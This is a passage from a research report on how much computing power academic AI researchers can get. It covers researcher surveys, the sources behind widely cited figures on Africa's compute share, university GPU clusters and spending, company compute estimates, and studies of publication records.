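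The survey asked researchers about the project of theirs that had contributed most to their field. Ninety percent said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to it, while 52 percent said this of large amounts of compute and 51 percent of unique data. Few researchers would say that their best work took no skill, so the 90 percent figure is not very informative. Another question forced a choice by asking what they would spend money on first if their current project's budget doubled. Fifty-two percent would hire people, and about a fifth would buy compute.

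Respondents also rejected and abandoned projects more often because they lacked data or people than because they lacked compute. Still, over two years, 76 percent had at least "sometimes" revised a project because they didn't have enough compute, and 57 percent had rejected at least one project for that reason.

Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers. Academics had spent much less on their most compute-intensive project, but the two groups reported about the same number of GPU-hours and were about equally worried about future access. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that the academics may have used cheaper, slower GPUs, which a count of hours would not show. Academics were also more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access. According to a 2023 CSET report on the same survey, most academics did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for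 industry.

Respondents who already used a lot of compute were the exception. Those whose largest projects had taken more GPU-hours worried more about having enough compute in future and had more often changed their plans because of a shortage. Academics whose projects had taken the most GPU-hours were the most worried. Gelles and her co-authors conclude that if a government offers compute to everybody, heavy users may take it up fastest, and the gap between them and other researchers may grow.

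Survey respondents also said which of five kinds of government help would be useful. Grants came first, with 325 votes, and compute second, with 268, ahead of data and technical staff. In AIhub's interview *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita said that many researchers wanted money they could spend as they saw fit, without bureaucracy.

### Language researchers in 2021

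*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) is the oldest of the three surveys and covers natural language processing (NLP), the field closest to open language models. In July 2021 the researchers emailed the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main NLP society, and advertised the survey on Twitter. They received 312 replies in 17 days. Students made up 38.5 percent of respondents and industry researchers about a quarter, and nobody replied from Africa.

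Of the 229 people who said how many GPUs they could use, 62 percent had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had more than 100 each and together accounted for 86 percent of the roughly 11,200 GPUs in the survey. That share is uncertain because a single answer of 3,000 GPUs makes up over a quarter of the total, and colleagues who share a cluster may each have counted the same machines.

In the previous year, 57.4 percent of respondents had been unable to run an experiment important to one of their projects. About a third often or always lacked the resources to reproduce an earlier result, and students had this problem significantly more often than researchers at large companies. Reviewers had asked 30 percent of respondents for extra experiments they could not afford, and most of those respondents thought the criticism was unjustified.

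Like CSET, Lee and colleagues found no significant difference in compute between academia and industry. A few people at large companies had enormous resources, but most industry researchers did not. Both surveys are too old to show whether this is still true.

### Where the five percent figure for Africa comes from

The widely repeated claim that only 5 percent of Africa's AI researchers have adequate compute comes from *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power it needs* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), a guest post on the website of the United Nations Development Programme. Alexander Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, an organisation that promotes AI in Africa, and Celina Lee founded Zindi, a network of African data scientists. They looked at data on the compute used by 11,000 Zindi members. One percent had GPUs at their workplace and 4 percent paid for GPUs in the cloud. The other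 95 percent worked on ordinary laptops or used Google Colab, which offers limited free access to GPUs.

So the 5 percent describes the members of one network, and Tsado and Lee do not explain how many of them do research, or how and when usage was measured. They put the cost of two hours a day on an A100 at $1,000 a month, or about $17 an hour. That is oddly high, since the Amazon price that Khandelwal and colleagues quote from the same year works out at under $2 per GPU-hour, although on a five-year contract. Perhaps Tsado and Lee priced a server with several GPUs, in which case the people who paid for cloud access had more compute than the post suggests. They were also arguing for a $15 million investment in African GPU clusters.

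Later accounts have made the figure sound firmer. ITWeb Brainstorm, a South African trade publication, called the analysis a "survey" and referred to "those polled". The World Economic Forum described Zindi's members as "AI innovators" and wrote that only 5 percent of them have "reliable access to advanced compute".

Nobody knows the percentage for university researchers, though access may well be as bad as the figure implies. Some have a campus cluster, which a freelance data scientist lacks, and others have nothing.

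A more recent survey documents its methods much better. For *Mapping Scientific Computing to Power Research, Big Data, and AI in Africa* (2026), Korir, Mwangi and colleagues asked African institutions in March and April 2026 to rate their own computing. They recruited through the mailing lists of the Science for Africa Foundation, professional networks and LinkedIn, and received 118 submissions from 28 countries. They kept 67 and dropped the rest as incomplete or inconsistent, which could make computing look better than it is if the institutions with the fewest computing staff had the most trouble with the form.

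The average score was 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 3. GPUs, ordinary processors, software and connectivity were among the weakest areas. Many institutions that had GPUs lacked people who knew how to run them, and import restrictions and slow purchasing made new GPUs hard to get. Korir and colleagues conclude that the problem is "not hardware scarcity alone". They do not estimate how many GPUs a researcher can use, so their survey cannot confirm or replace the 5 percent figure.

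Their scores for individual countries should also be interpreted cautiously. To keep a handful of replies from producing extreme results, they added five imaginary replies at the continental average to each country's real ones. For a country with two real replies, five-sevenths of the score therefore comes from the continental average. This partly explains why the scores on their map range only from about 35 to 50 percent.

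### Other surveys from 2025 and 2026

There is little recent evidence from outside Africa. *FAIR-Compute* (2026), a British study of how to share research computing, includes a survey from April to June 2026 with ten responses. Six came from people who run or support computing systems and four from funders, policy staff and institutions, so the survey describes users only secondhand. In 2025, the University of Colorado Boulder surveyed its researchers about their use of AI and the support they needed, but the results, published as the *CU Research Computing AI/ML Survey*, cover only one campus. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* draws on a survey of 229 first authors and an analysis of papers from 2022 to 2024.

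### Why the surveys disagree

Much of the disagreement between the surveys comes from differences in what they asked. Khandelwal's team asked only about compute, and Lee's team did not ask about staff or data as obstacles. CSET asked people to weigh compute against both, and a researcher can easily be short of GPUs and colleagues at the same time. The surveys roughly agree on the simpler question of whether a lack of compute stops work. In CSET's survey, 57 percent had rejected a project, which is close to the 57.4 percent of NLP researchers who could not run an important experiment, although the wording and the period differ.

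The surveys also reached different people. CSET's respondents included many who worked on computer vision, robotics and reinforcement learning, and 143 who worked on language. Micah Musser, lead author on CSET's 2023 report, argued in The Hill that policy should suit the whole field and "not just … a few important but anomalous language models". That is a fair argument about national AI policy, but this report is about access to large open language models. The best people to ask about that are those who need a lot of compute, and in CSET's survey they were the ones who worried about compute.

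CSET's list of academics also included only people who had already published at leading venues, so it left out anyone whom a lack of compute had kept from publishing there.

The surveys are also dated. Lee and colleagues ran theirs sixteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and CSET ran most of its survey five months before the release. Far fewer people then wanted to experiment on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Khandelwal's team ran its survey in April 2024, when large models were widely used, but still three months before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B.

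The hardest problem with these surveys is self-selection. People who cannot get compute may choose projects that don't need it, and then truthfully report that compute is not holding them back. Suppose a doctoral student wants to study how safety training works in a very large model but has only two desktop GPUs. She writes her thesis on a model with 7 billion parameters instead. Three years later, she has never abandoned a project for lack of GPUs, and she most wants a research assistant. Her answers would support the view that talent is scarcer than compute, even though she chose her topic because she lacked compute.

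Gelles and Kinoshita told AIhub that academics without much compute have "already figured out how to work without it" and have settled into suitable subfields, which they think explains much of their result. They added that the next set of researchers might still benefit from more compute. One respondent to their survey described choosing such a subfield and wasn't unhappy about it, because there were "several lifetimes worth of projects" that needed little compute.

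If that respondent is right, self-selection does little harm to individual researchers, but it may do more to the field. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model linking images and text. Researchers first credited its success largely to its training objective, and it took years for controlled experiments to show that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Academic labs are well placed to run such experiments but often avoid them because they involve pre-training.

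These surveys cannot measure how much research is lost in this way, since they asked about projects that people had at least considered. Because of self-selection, the low concern that CSET found among people who use little compute is poor evidence that more compute would make no difference to them.

### What has changed since 2024

The GPU counts in the older surveys are now mostly out of date. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* reports that, among NLP conference papers that describe their hardware, the share using a single GPU has fallen and the share using 3 to 16 has grown. The A100 replaced the older V100 as the most common GPU in 2023 and remained so in 2025. Papers using more than 32 GPUs remained rare. These figures come from published work, and many papers don't report their hardware. Only about half of those at the two larger conferences named the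 GPU model.

The questions are also out of date. Neither Lee's nor Khandelwal's questionnaire asked about spending on APIs, through which many researchers now use large models. A researcher with no GPU but a few thousand dollars a year for API queries would have counted as having almost no compute, even though they can run large experiments on models too large for any campus machine. All three surveys were aimed at people who work on AI itself, so they mostly missed the linguists, doctors and social scientists who now want to run open models on their own data.

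Small institutions are also understudied. Allen and Taufer note that the main annual survey of American computing departments covers only those that award doctorates, so there is little systematic data on how funding trends affect regional universities and colleges that mainly teach undergraduates. They call for new surveys and interviews that include researchers at these schools.

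## Counts of hardware and spending across universities and countries

Nobody seems to have systematically counted the GPUs at universities, although a count would avoid the bias that comes from who chooses to answer a survey. Some universities announce what they buy, and two surveys track what American universities spend on computing research. The research group Epoch AI estimates how much computing hardware the largest AI companies have, and a team from Oxford and the Australian National University has mapped the countries where cloud companies offer GPUs.

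### Campus clusters

Harvard's Kempner Institute, a centre for research on natural and artificial intelligence, has one of the largest academic clusters in the United States. Its 1,144 GPUs include 424 H200s and 384 H100s, according to The Harvard Crimson. The institute opened in 2022 with a $500 million gift from Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, spread over 15 years. It has reportedly set aside $150 million of the gift, an average of $10 million a year, for computing, including engineers' salaries.

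Kempner normally limits each user to 16 GPUs at once and each account, which several people can share, to 96. Sixteen H200s have 2,256 GB of memory, so an affiliate who gets 16 can run Kimi K3 at 4 bits. But about 70 people using 16 GPUs each would fill the cluster. Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs the institute, calls demand for GPUs around Harvard "essentially infinite".

Harvard is considering spending about $25 million on a second cluster of roughly the same size, open to the whole university. Sabatini estimates that this would double Harvard's AI capacity. The sum is not final, and it looks low for a cluster of that size. At Yuan and Long's price of $350,000 for an eight-GPU server, $25 million would buy about 570 GPUs, half as many as Kempner has. Harvard may expect a discount or plan to buy fewer but faster chips.

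Other universities' figures are older. Klyman, Bao and colleagues reported in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) that the University of Texas at Austin planned to buy 600 H100s and Princeton 300, which put both among the best-equipped universities in the world. Harvard announced its 384 H100s in 2023, and its Kempner Institute now has three times that many GPUs, so the Texas and Princeton figures may also be well out of date.

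The best counts from poorly equipped institutions come from Africa. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2026) publicly maps the continent's high-performance machines, using manufacturers' reports, academic papers and government records. It counts up to 35 supercomputers in 11 countries. Most of these machines rely on ordinary processors and do traditional scientific work such as weather forecasting. The table lists the five GPU machines it describes alongside the American clusters.

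| Cluster | GPUs | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Kempner Institute, Harvard | 1,144 | 424 H200s, 384 H100s, 336 others |
| University of Texas at Austin (2024 plan) | 600 | H100 |
| Princeton (2024 plan) | 300 | H100 |
| University of Virginia, neuroscience cluster | 36 | Grace Hopper |
| Taouey, Senegal | 48 | V100 |
| Lengau, South Africa | 36 | V100 |
| Toubkal, Morocco | about 32 | 20 A100s, 12 H100s |
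| National supercomputer, Côte d'Ivoire | 24 | K80 |
| DGX A100, Tunisia | 8 | A100 |

The five African machines have about 148 GPUs in total, an eighth as many as Kempner has, and only about 40 are A100s or newer.

Lengau and the Virginia cluster have 36 GPUs each, but Lengau's are V100s, which Nvidia launched in 2017, while Virginia's are Grace Hoppers, which are two generations newer. Manouan and colleagues point out that flash attention, a standard technique for handling long texts efficiently, relies on features that Nvidia introduced with the A100 generation. Older cards may run current models slowly or not at all, so counting GPUs alone makes Lengau look better equipped than it is.

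Manouan and colleagues' comparison of speeds, by contrast, makes Toubkal look slower than it is. They compare its 3.15 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) with 72 to 144 for a single server with eight B200s. Toubkal's figure is for the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations need, while Nvidia's is for 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, which chips do much faster. Toubkal's figure also predates its GPUs. The researchers estimate that the machine may reach about 60 petaflops with them.

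A university's GPUs are not always available to everyone on campus. The University of Virginia used a National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant to buy its 36 Grace Hopper chips, which combine a GPU with an ordinary processor. They are reserved for NIH-funded investigators doing neuroscience-related research, and an advisory committee must approve each project, according to UVA Research News' *36 Grace Hopper Superchips Coming to UVA to Support Brain Data Research* (2026). Any count of the university's hardware would include all 36, even though a linguist there who wants to run GLM-5.3 cannot use them.

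GPUs per researcher would be a fairer measure than GPUs per campus, but the announcements give the number of chips but not how many people share them. The nearest substitutes are caps such as Kempner's limit of 16 GPUs per user and survey answers such as the four GPUs that the typical respondent in Khandelwal's survey could use.

### Research spending in the United States

Spending figures cover far more universities than hardware announcements do, although much of the money pays for people. The federal Higher Education Research and Development (HERD) survey asks universities how much they spend on research in each field, including from their own funds. Using HERD data for fiscal year 2024, Allen and Taufer report median spending of $6.1 million at R1 universities, the most research-intensive class, in EPSCoR states, which receive little federal research money, and $14.9 million at R1 universities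 elsewhere.

University research spending across all fields is also concentrated. The 69 American members of the Association of American Universities accounted for 60 percent of it that year, according to the AAU.

The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports externally funded research spending at departments that award doctorates in computing. Among the 57 American departments that reported every year, the median rose from $6.6 million in 2020 to $10 million in 2025, not adjusted for inflation. The typical department in this group therefore spends about as much on all its externally funded research as Kempner's gift provides each year for computing alone.

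The 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million in 2024 to $45.5 million in 2025, while the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed and stayed between $2 million and $5 million. Only five or six of the 57 departments are above the 90th percentile, so a few very large awards could have caused the increase. Allen and Taufer see it as part of a wider shift towards fewer, larger grants. The National Science Foundation's total funding held steady in fiscal year 2025, but it made about 20 percent fewer new awards and funded 19 percent of proposals, down from 26 percent.

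Large departments spend more than small ones. The table shows the Taulbee medians by number of tenure-track faculty and adds spending per professor, calculated using the midpoint of each size band, and the price of a $350,000 server as a share of the department's annual spending.

| Tenure-track faculty | Departments | Median external spending | Per professor (approx.) | One eight-GPU server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
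| 1–25 | 25 | $3.3 million | $250,000 | 11% |
| 26–50 | 43 | $10.8 million | $285,000 | 3% |
| 51–75 | 18 | $20.6 million | $330,000 | 2% |
| Over 75 | 7 | $25.4 million | – | 1% |

A professor in a small department has roughly three-quarters as much money as one in a department of 51 to 75, a much smaller gap than the one between the departments' totals. But a server costs the same for both departments, and the small one has fewer people to share the cost and keep the machine busy. Total spending may therefore matter more than spending per head for running large open models.

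R2 universities, the next class down from R1, have less still. Among departments that reported, the median was $3.4 million for the 11 at R2 universities and $11.4 million for the 79 at R1 universities. The 90th percentile at R2 universities was below the R1 median.

These figures probably understate the differences between institutions. About 30 percent of the American departments in the Taulbee survey gave no spending figure, and only five of the 57 departments in the trend data are at R2 universities. The survey does not cover colleges without doctoral programmes in computing, which include most liberal arts colleges.

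### Universities and companies

The largest companies have hundreds of times as much compute as the best-equipped universities. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025. It converts different chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed, usually in 8-bit arithmetic. The last column below shows each estimate divided by Kempner's 1,144 GPUs, counting each GPU as an H100, which probably overstates Kempner's compute.

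| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Multiple of Kempner |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | about 1,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | about 1,400 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | about 1,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | about 870 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | about 540 |

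OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over several years, and it did so in gigawatts of power rather than chips. For the others, Epoch AI combines power figures with spending, press reports and analysts' estimates. It acknowledges "some guesswork" in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use chips for advertising and other products, and Google rents some out.

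Companies also use compute to serve customers, which universities mostly don't. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and development in 2025, so comparing only research compute would give a multiple of around 760. The gap has probably grown. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute increased 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Kempner took about three years to triple its number of GPUs.

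The gap in computing between companies and universities matters less to someone who only wants to run an open model, because Kimi K3 needs eight B300 GPUs whether OpenAI or a university runs it.

H100-equivalents also leave out memory, which determines whether a model fits. An H200 has 141 GB of memory and an H100 has 80 GB, but both count as one H100-equivalent because their peak arithmetic speed is the same.

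Ownership is even more concentrated than use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. Most of these companies rent out part of their compute, and a professor with a cloud budget can use an Amazon GPU as easily as a start-up can. The universities' own share is unknown because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists only the largest owners and China separately and groups all other owners together.

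### Mapping compute by country

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) made the first map of where customers can rent GPUs in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. In October 2023 they checked the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Cloud companies group their data centres into regions, and the researchers recorded which Nvidia chips were available in each of 187 regions in 39 countries (counting Hong Kong separately).

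One study sorted countries into three groups. The "Compute North" hosts chips suited to training models, the "Compute South" has only chips better suited to running them, and "Compute Deserts" have no public cloud GPUs. Seventeen countries had A100s or H100s, and 13 had nothing newer than the V100. Nine more had cloud regions without any of these GPUs, and most of the world had no region at all. H100s were available in eight US regions and one in the Netherlands. South Africa was the only African country on the list, with V100s in one of its three regions.

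Despite the names, the groups don't divide neatly into rich and poor countries. Cloud regions in Switzerland had only V100s, which puts it in the Compute South, and those in Norway, Belgium and Finland had no GPUs. Yet a Swiss respondent to Khandelwal's survey was looking forward to a national pool of 10,000 H100s. The map leaves out government supercomputers and private clusters, so it can be badly wrong about the computing available to a country's academics.

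A bigger weakness is that it counts regions rather than chips, so a region with a few dozen GPUs counts the same as one with tens of thousands. By this measure China was ahead of the United States, with 27 GPU regions to 22. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. That estimate measures ownership rather than location, and it excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Even so, the difference is far too large for a count of regions to show reliably how much compute a country has. Lehdonvirta and his co-authors asked people at the cloud companies for GPU numbers, but none would give any.

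The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, now runs an automated version of the map. *AI compute* describes how the OECD queries the cloud companies' systems and grades each location by whether its best chip can train models, fine-tune them or only run them. The V100 now counts as good enough for fine-tuning. The top grade includes both the A40, with 48 GB of memory, and the B300, with six times as much, so the grade is little help in judging who could run Kimi K3. The map still shows whether a chip is available but not how many there are.

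A 2025 update by the Oxford researchers found AI compute in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*. The earlier figures were 30 and 17, but the update covered nine cloud companies instead of six, so some of the newly counted countries may have had GPUs all along.

For many researchers it hardly matters which country the GPUs are in. The World Bank describes compute as "highly tradable across borders", and a researcher in Norway can rent a server in the Netherlands. Location matters more when the law requires data such as hospital records to stay in the country, and it can also matter when paying is difficult. Manouan and colleagues note that cloud companies generally want an international bank card and charge in dollars, while only about 4 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card in 2021. Far more people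 use mobile money, but cloud companies rarely accept it. A university may have other ways to pay, but its bill still rises when the local currency falls against the dollar.

### Where the "under 1 percent" figure for Africa comes from

The common claim that Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's compute began as an estimate of data centre capacity. The property consultancy Knight Frank cited that estimate in April 2021, in *Data centres are a growing investment opportunity in Africa*, and credited it to the research firm Xalam Analytics. *Data centres in Africa report*, also from 2021, gives Xalam's figure more narrowly, as a share of co-location capacity, meaning space in data centres that rent to many customers.

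Neither version was about GPUs. The industry measures data centres by their power in megawatts, and that power can run either a bank's payment system or a language model.

Later accounts blur the difference between data centre capacity and compute. *How shared digital infrastructure can bridge the gap in Africa* (World Economic Forum, 2025) correctly gives the figure as a share of data centre capacity, but uses it to warn about "nations without compute power". By 2026 Xalam itself had changed its wording. *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute* (Okonji, 2026) reports that Xalam's managing partner, Guy Zibi, told a webinar that Africa had 500 to 600 megawatts of data centre capacity and under 1 percent of global compute capacity. *Africa’s data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the Africa Data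 Centres Association puts the share at 0.6 percent but the capacity at only 360 megawatts. The two organisations presumably define capacity differently.

Zibi also put Africa's share of AI compute at roughly 0.2 percent. This is closer to what people usually mean, and it suggests that "under 1 percent" makes Africa's position look better than it is. But even 0.2 percent may be too high. Epoch AI's estimate for Google implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, and 0.2 percent of that is 40,000. Cassava Technologies, which has one of the continent's largest AI projects, plans to install up to 12,000 GPUs across several countries. Commercial data centres in South Africa may hold enough chips to make up the difference, or Xalam may be using a different world total.

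Manouan and colleagues cite a UN-led coalition that documented demand for 7 million GPU-hours to train AI models in Africa. If that is a year's demand, about 800 GPUs running around the clock would meet it, which is fewer than Kempner has. The true need is probably higher, because people who have never had access to a cluster are unlikely to have planned work that requires one.

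## Publication records: computing power, authorship and citations

Hardware counts show that some universities have far more GPUs than others, but not how this affects their research. Publication records can help show this, because conference papers name their authors' institutions, many describe the hardware used, and databases track citations. Four studies have used these records at scale. The two older ones examine who publishes as AI research comes to need more compute, while the two newer ones examine how much hardware papers report and whether those reporting more are cited more often.

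### Who gained and who lost after 2012

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examines how deep learning changed who publishes. It covers 171,394 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at 57 leading computer science conferences, 10 of them in AI and 47 in other areas such as software engineering and mobile computing. Ahmed and Wahed date the rise of deep learning to 2012, when a neural network trained on GPUs unexpectedly won the ImageNet image recognition contest. After that, AI researchers increasingly needed GPUs, while computing needs in most of computer science changed little.

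A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, since companies might have been publishing more in every field. Comparing AI conferences with the average of the others works only if the two were moving in parallel before 2012, and Ahmed and Wahed could not confirm that. They therefore used the generalised synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened at each AI conference without deep learning. For any group of institutions, such as large technology companies, they model the number of papers at conference i in year t as

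Y(i,t) = θ(i,t) × D(i,t) + β × X(i,t) + λ(i) × f(t) + α(i) + η(t) + ε(i,t)

D is 1 for AI conferences from 2012 onward and 0 otherwise, so θ is the effect to be measured. X is the conference's total number of papers, α is a fixed level for each conference, η is a shift that all conferences share in a given year, and ε is the remaining error. The f term represents a few hidden field-wide trends, and λ is how strongly they affect each conference. For instance, a wave of corporate hiring might affect database conferences more than theory conferences.

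The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the hidden trends for the whole period from the 47 conferences outside AI.
2. For each AI conference, use only the years before 2012 to find the values of λ that best reproduce its record.
3. Combine those values with the trends after 2012 to predict how many papers the group would have published there.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual number, and average the differences over conferences and years.

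If a group were predicted to publish 60 papers at one conference in 2018 but published 46, the effect would be −14.

Ahmed and Wahed counted papers in two ways. In the whole count, a paper counts once for every group with an author on it, so a joint paper by Google and Stanford counts fully for both. In the fractional count, they divided one point per paper among its authors and their affiliations. The table gives the average effect per AI conference per year, with universities grouped by their position in the QS world ranking.

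| Group | Whole count | Fractional count |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | +46.6 | +26.0 |
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

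Companies and the top 50 universities gained, and universities below rank 200 lost on either count. (Ahmed and Wahed's text once gives the loss for ranks 201–300 as 8 papers, but their table and introduction give 14, and their checks with other rankings come within one paper of 14.) The companies gained mostly by working with universities. They published about 41 more joint papers per conference per year, but only 8 more on their own. About 26 of the joint papers had an author from a top-50 university, and 4 had an author from a university ranked 301–500. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found that joint papers at leading AI conferences had become much more common since about 2010.

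Historically Black colleges and universities in the United States showed no measurable change, perhaps because they already published so few papers at the AI conferences. They had 260 in twenty years, 157 of them from South Carolina State University.

Ahmed and Wahed tested the method on cases where it should find no effect. When they treated two software engineering conferences as AI conferences, the large technology companies showed no gain. When they moved the assumed date of the shock to 2009, the companies showed no significant gain at the actual AI conferences. These are good tests of whether something happened in AI around 2012, but they are less useful for determining what it was.

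Ahmed and Wahed's finding that lower-ranked universities were "crowded out" concerns their share of papers, which can fall even as the number they publish rises. The model holds the size of each conference constant, and in the fractional count the points always add up to the number of papers, so one group can gain only if another loses. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) reports that five leading AI venues published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. A group of universities whose share halved over that decade would still have published about five times as many papers.

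The synthetic control does not establish whether compute caused the shift. Deep learning made GPUs, large datasets and a small number of trained people valuable at the same time, and the method measures their combined effect. Ahmed and Wahed cite a finding that large companies hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Their later article in *Science*, written with Neil Thompson, also treats compute as one of three ingredients. MIT IDE's summary of that article, *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, lists them as computing power, large datasets and highly skilled researchers, and describes industry as increasingly dominant in all three.

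To isolate the effect of compute, Ahmed and Wahed added OpenAI's estimates of how much the best-known models used each year. In years when those models used more, companies' presence at AI conferences grew and that of universities ranked below 100 shrank. But the estimates provide only one number per year for the entire field, and the data don't cover any institution's own GPUs. Anything else that rose steadily in AI between 2012 and 2019, including salaries, would fit the results about as well.

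Their analysis of wording in abstracts from AAAI, a leading AI conference, is more suggestive. GPUs came up more often in abstracts from technology companies and top-50 universities. Computational cost and older methods that run on ordinary processors, such as support vector machines, came up more in those from universities ranked 301–500. A shortage of GPUs could explain this difference, but so could a shortage of people trained in deep learning.

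### Compute-heavy topics and borrowed models

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) counted words such as "GPU", "parallelism" and "billion" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications from the 25 largest topics in machine learning. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10 percent rise in the use of these words within a topic was associated with a 1.73 percent fall in the proportion of papers written by academics alone. The fall was larger in natural language processing (2.43 percent) and language modelling (2.76 percent).

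Words in abstracts are only a rough measure of compute. The list also includes "size", "days", "memory" and "engineering", which appear in many papers whose experiments ran on a laptop. Besiroglu and his co-authors tried other reasonable lists and found the same pattern. A bigger problem is that the causation could run the other way. Their count covers all of a topic's papers, including those by companies, and compute words increased by 33 percent in company abstracts, compared with about 18 percent in academic ones. If companies moved into machine translation for commercial reasons and described their work in terms of scale, the compute words would rise and the academic share would fall even if no academic lacked GPUs.

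Their evidence on hardware is more direct. At the 2021 edition of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, teams with an industry author reported using hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. Around 30 percent of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic teams, so many of the other industry teams worked with much the same machines as academics.

Besiroglu and colleagues also argue that academics increasingly study models that companies have trained and released. Their example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT or related models rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021, or from 1.4 to 2.8 percent of all papers at the conference. The count includes papers by companies, so it does not show whether academics in particular studied BERT more.

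Better evidence comes from later work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that researchers adapt to many tasks. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* reports that Meta's Llama models were used most often and that about three-quarters of the papers had a senior author at a university. By Besiroglu and colleagues' count, the share of large-scale models built by academic labs fell from about 65 percent in the early 2010s to about 10 percent a decade later.

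Besiroglu and colleagues worry that a smaller academic role will mean less outside scrutiny of influential models. They measure openness partly by whether teams release their code. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, about 81 percent of purely academic teams had released their code, compared with a regression estimate of around 49 percent for purely industrial teams. The sample is small and ends in 2021. Code sharing has since become much more common, reaching 69 percent of empirical papers at the conferences that Coakley and colleagues examined for 2024.

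### The typical paper uses four GPUs

The foundation-model study is also the best source on how much hardware ordinary papers use. Its researchers searched the titles and abstracts of 34,828 papers accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and selected 5,889 that contained terms such as "large language model". The selected papers made up 2 percent of accepted papers in 2022 and 35 percent in 2024. The researchers then used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to extract details of GPUs, funding and data from the PDFs.

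Among accepted papers that reported a GPU count, the median was four. The mean was 46 because a few papers reported thousands. Khandelwal's respondents also typically said they could use four GPUs at one time, so the two kinds of evidence agree, at least for papers that disclose their hardware.

Only 16.51 percent of the papers stated how many GPUs they used, and 24.22 percent named the type. The first figure is probably too low, because GPT-4o mini, which was used to search the papers, missed some of the counts. When two researchers checked 312 papers by hand, they found a GPU count in 172, while the software had found one in 116. If it missed the same proportion everywhere, about 24 percent of all the papers state a count.

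Those 312 papers came from a survey the team ran between September and December 2024. The team recruited 229 first authors through university mailing lists and social media, paid each with a $20 gift card, and let them answer for up to five papers. The respondents came from 118 institutions and worked overwhelmingly at universities, with only 36 responses from industry. They gave GPU counts for 288 papers, while far fewer of the published versions included them. A typical project took four people about four months.

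The survey allowed a comparison, for 140 papers, between the number of GPUs the paper reported and the number its author remembered using. The author remembered using more GPUs than the paper stated in 46 percent of cases, fewer in 15 percent and the same number in 39 percent. Authors explained that they left some experiments out of the paper, and that they often ran work on several clusters but described only one. Published counts therefore omit failed runs and early attempts, which a group planning a similar project would also have to pay for.

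### Why the reporting gaps are shrinking

Coakley and colleagues used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five AI conferences for seven kinds of documentation, including a description of the hardware. Code and data sharing were already improving before conferences introduced reproducibility checklists, but the share of papers describing hardware rose by only about half a percentage point a year until 2018. From 2019, when NeurIPS brought in the first checklist, that share rose by 7.6 points a year across the five conferences and by nearly 12 points a year at NeurIPS itself. The timing suggests that asking for hardware details is an effective way to get them, although other things changed in those years and authors who dislike checklists can submit elsewhere.

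NeurIPS asks authors to report the type of machine they used, the compute for each experiment and the total for the project, including failed runs. Several other conferences ask for less, and ICLR and COLM require nothing specific.

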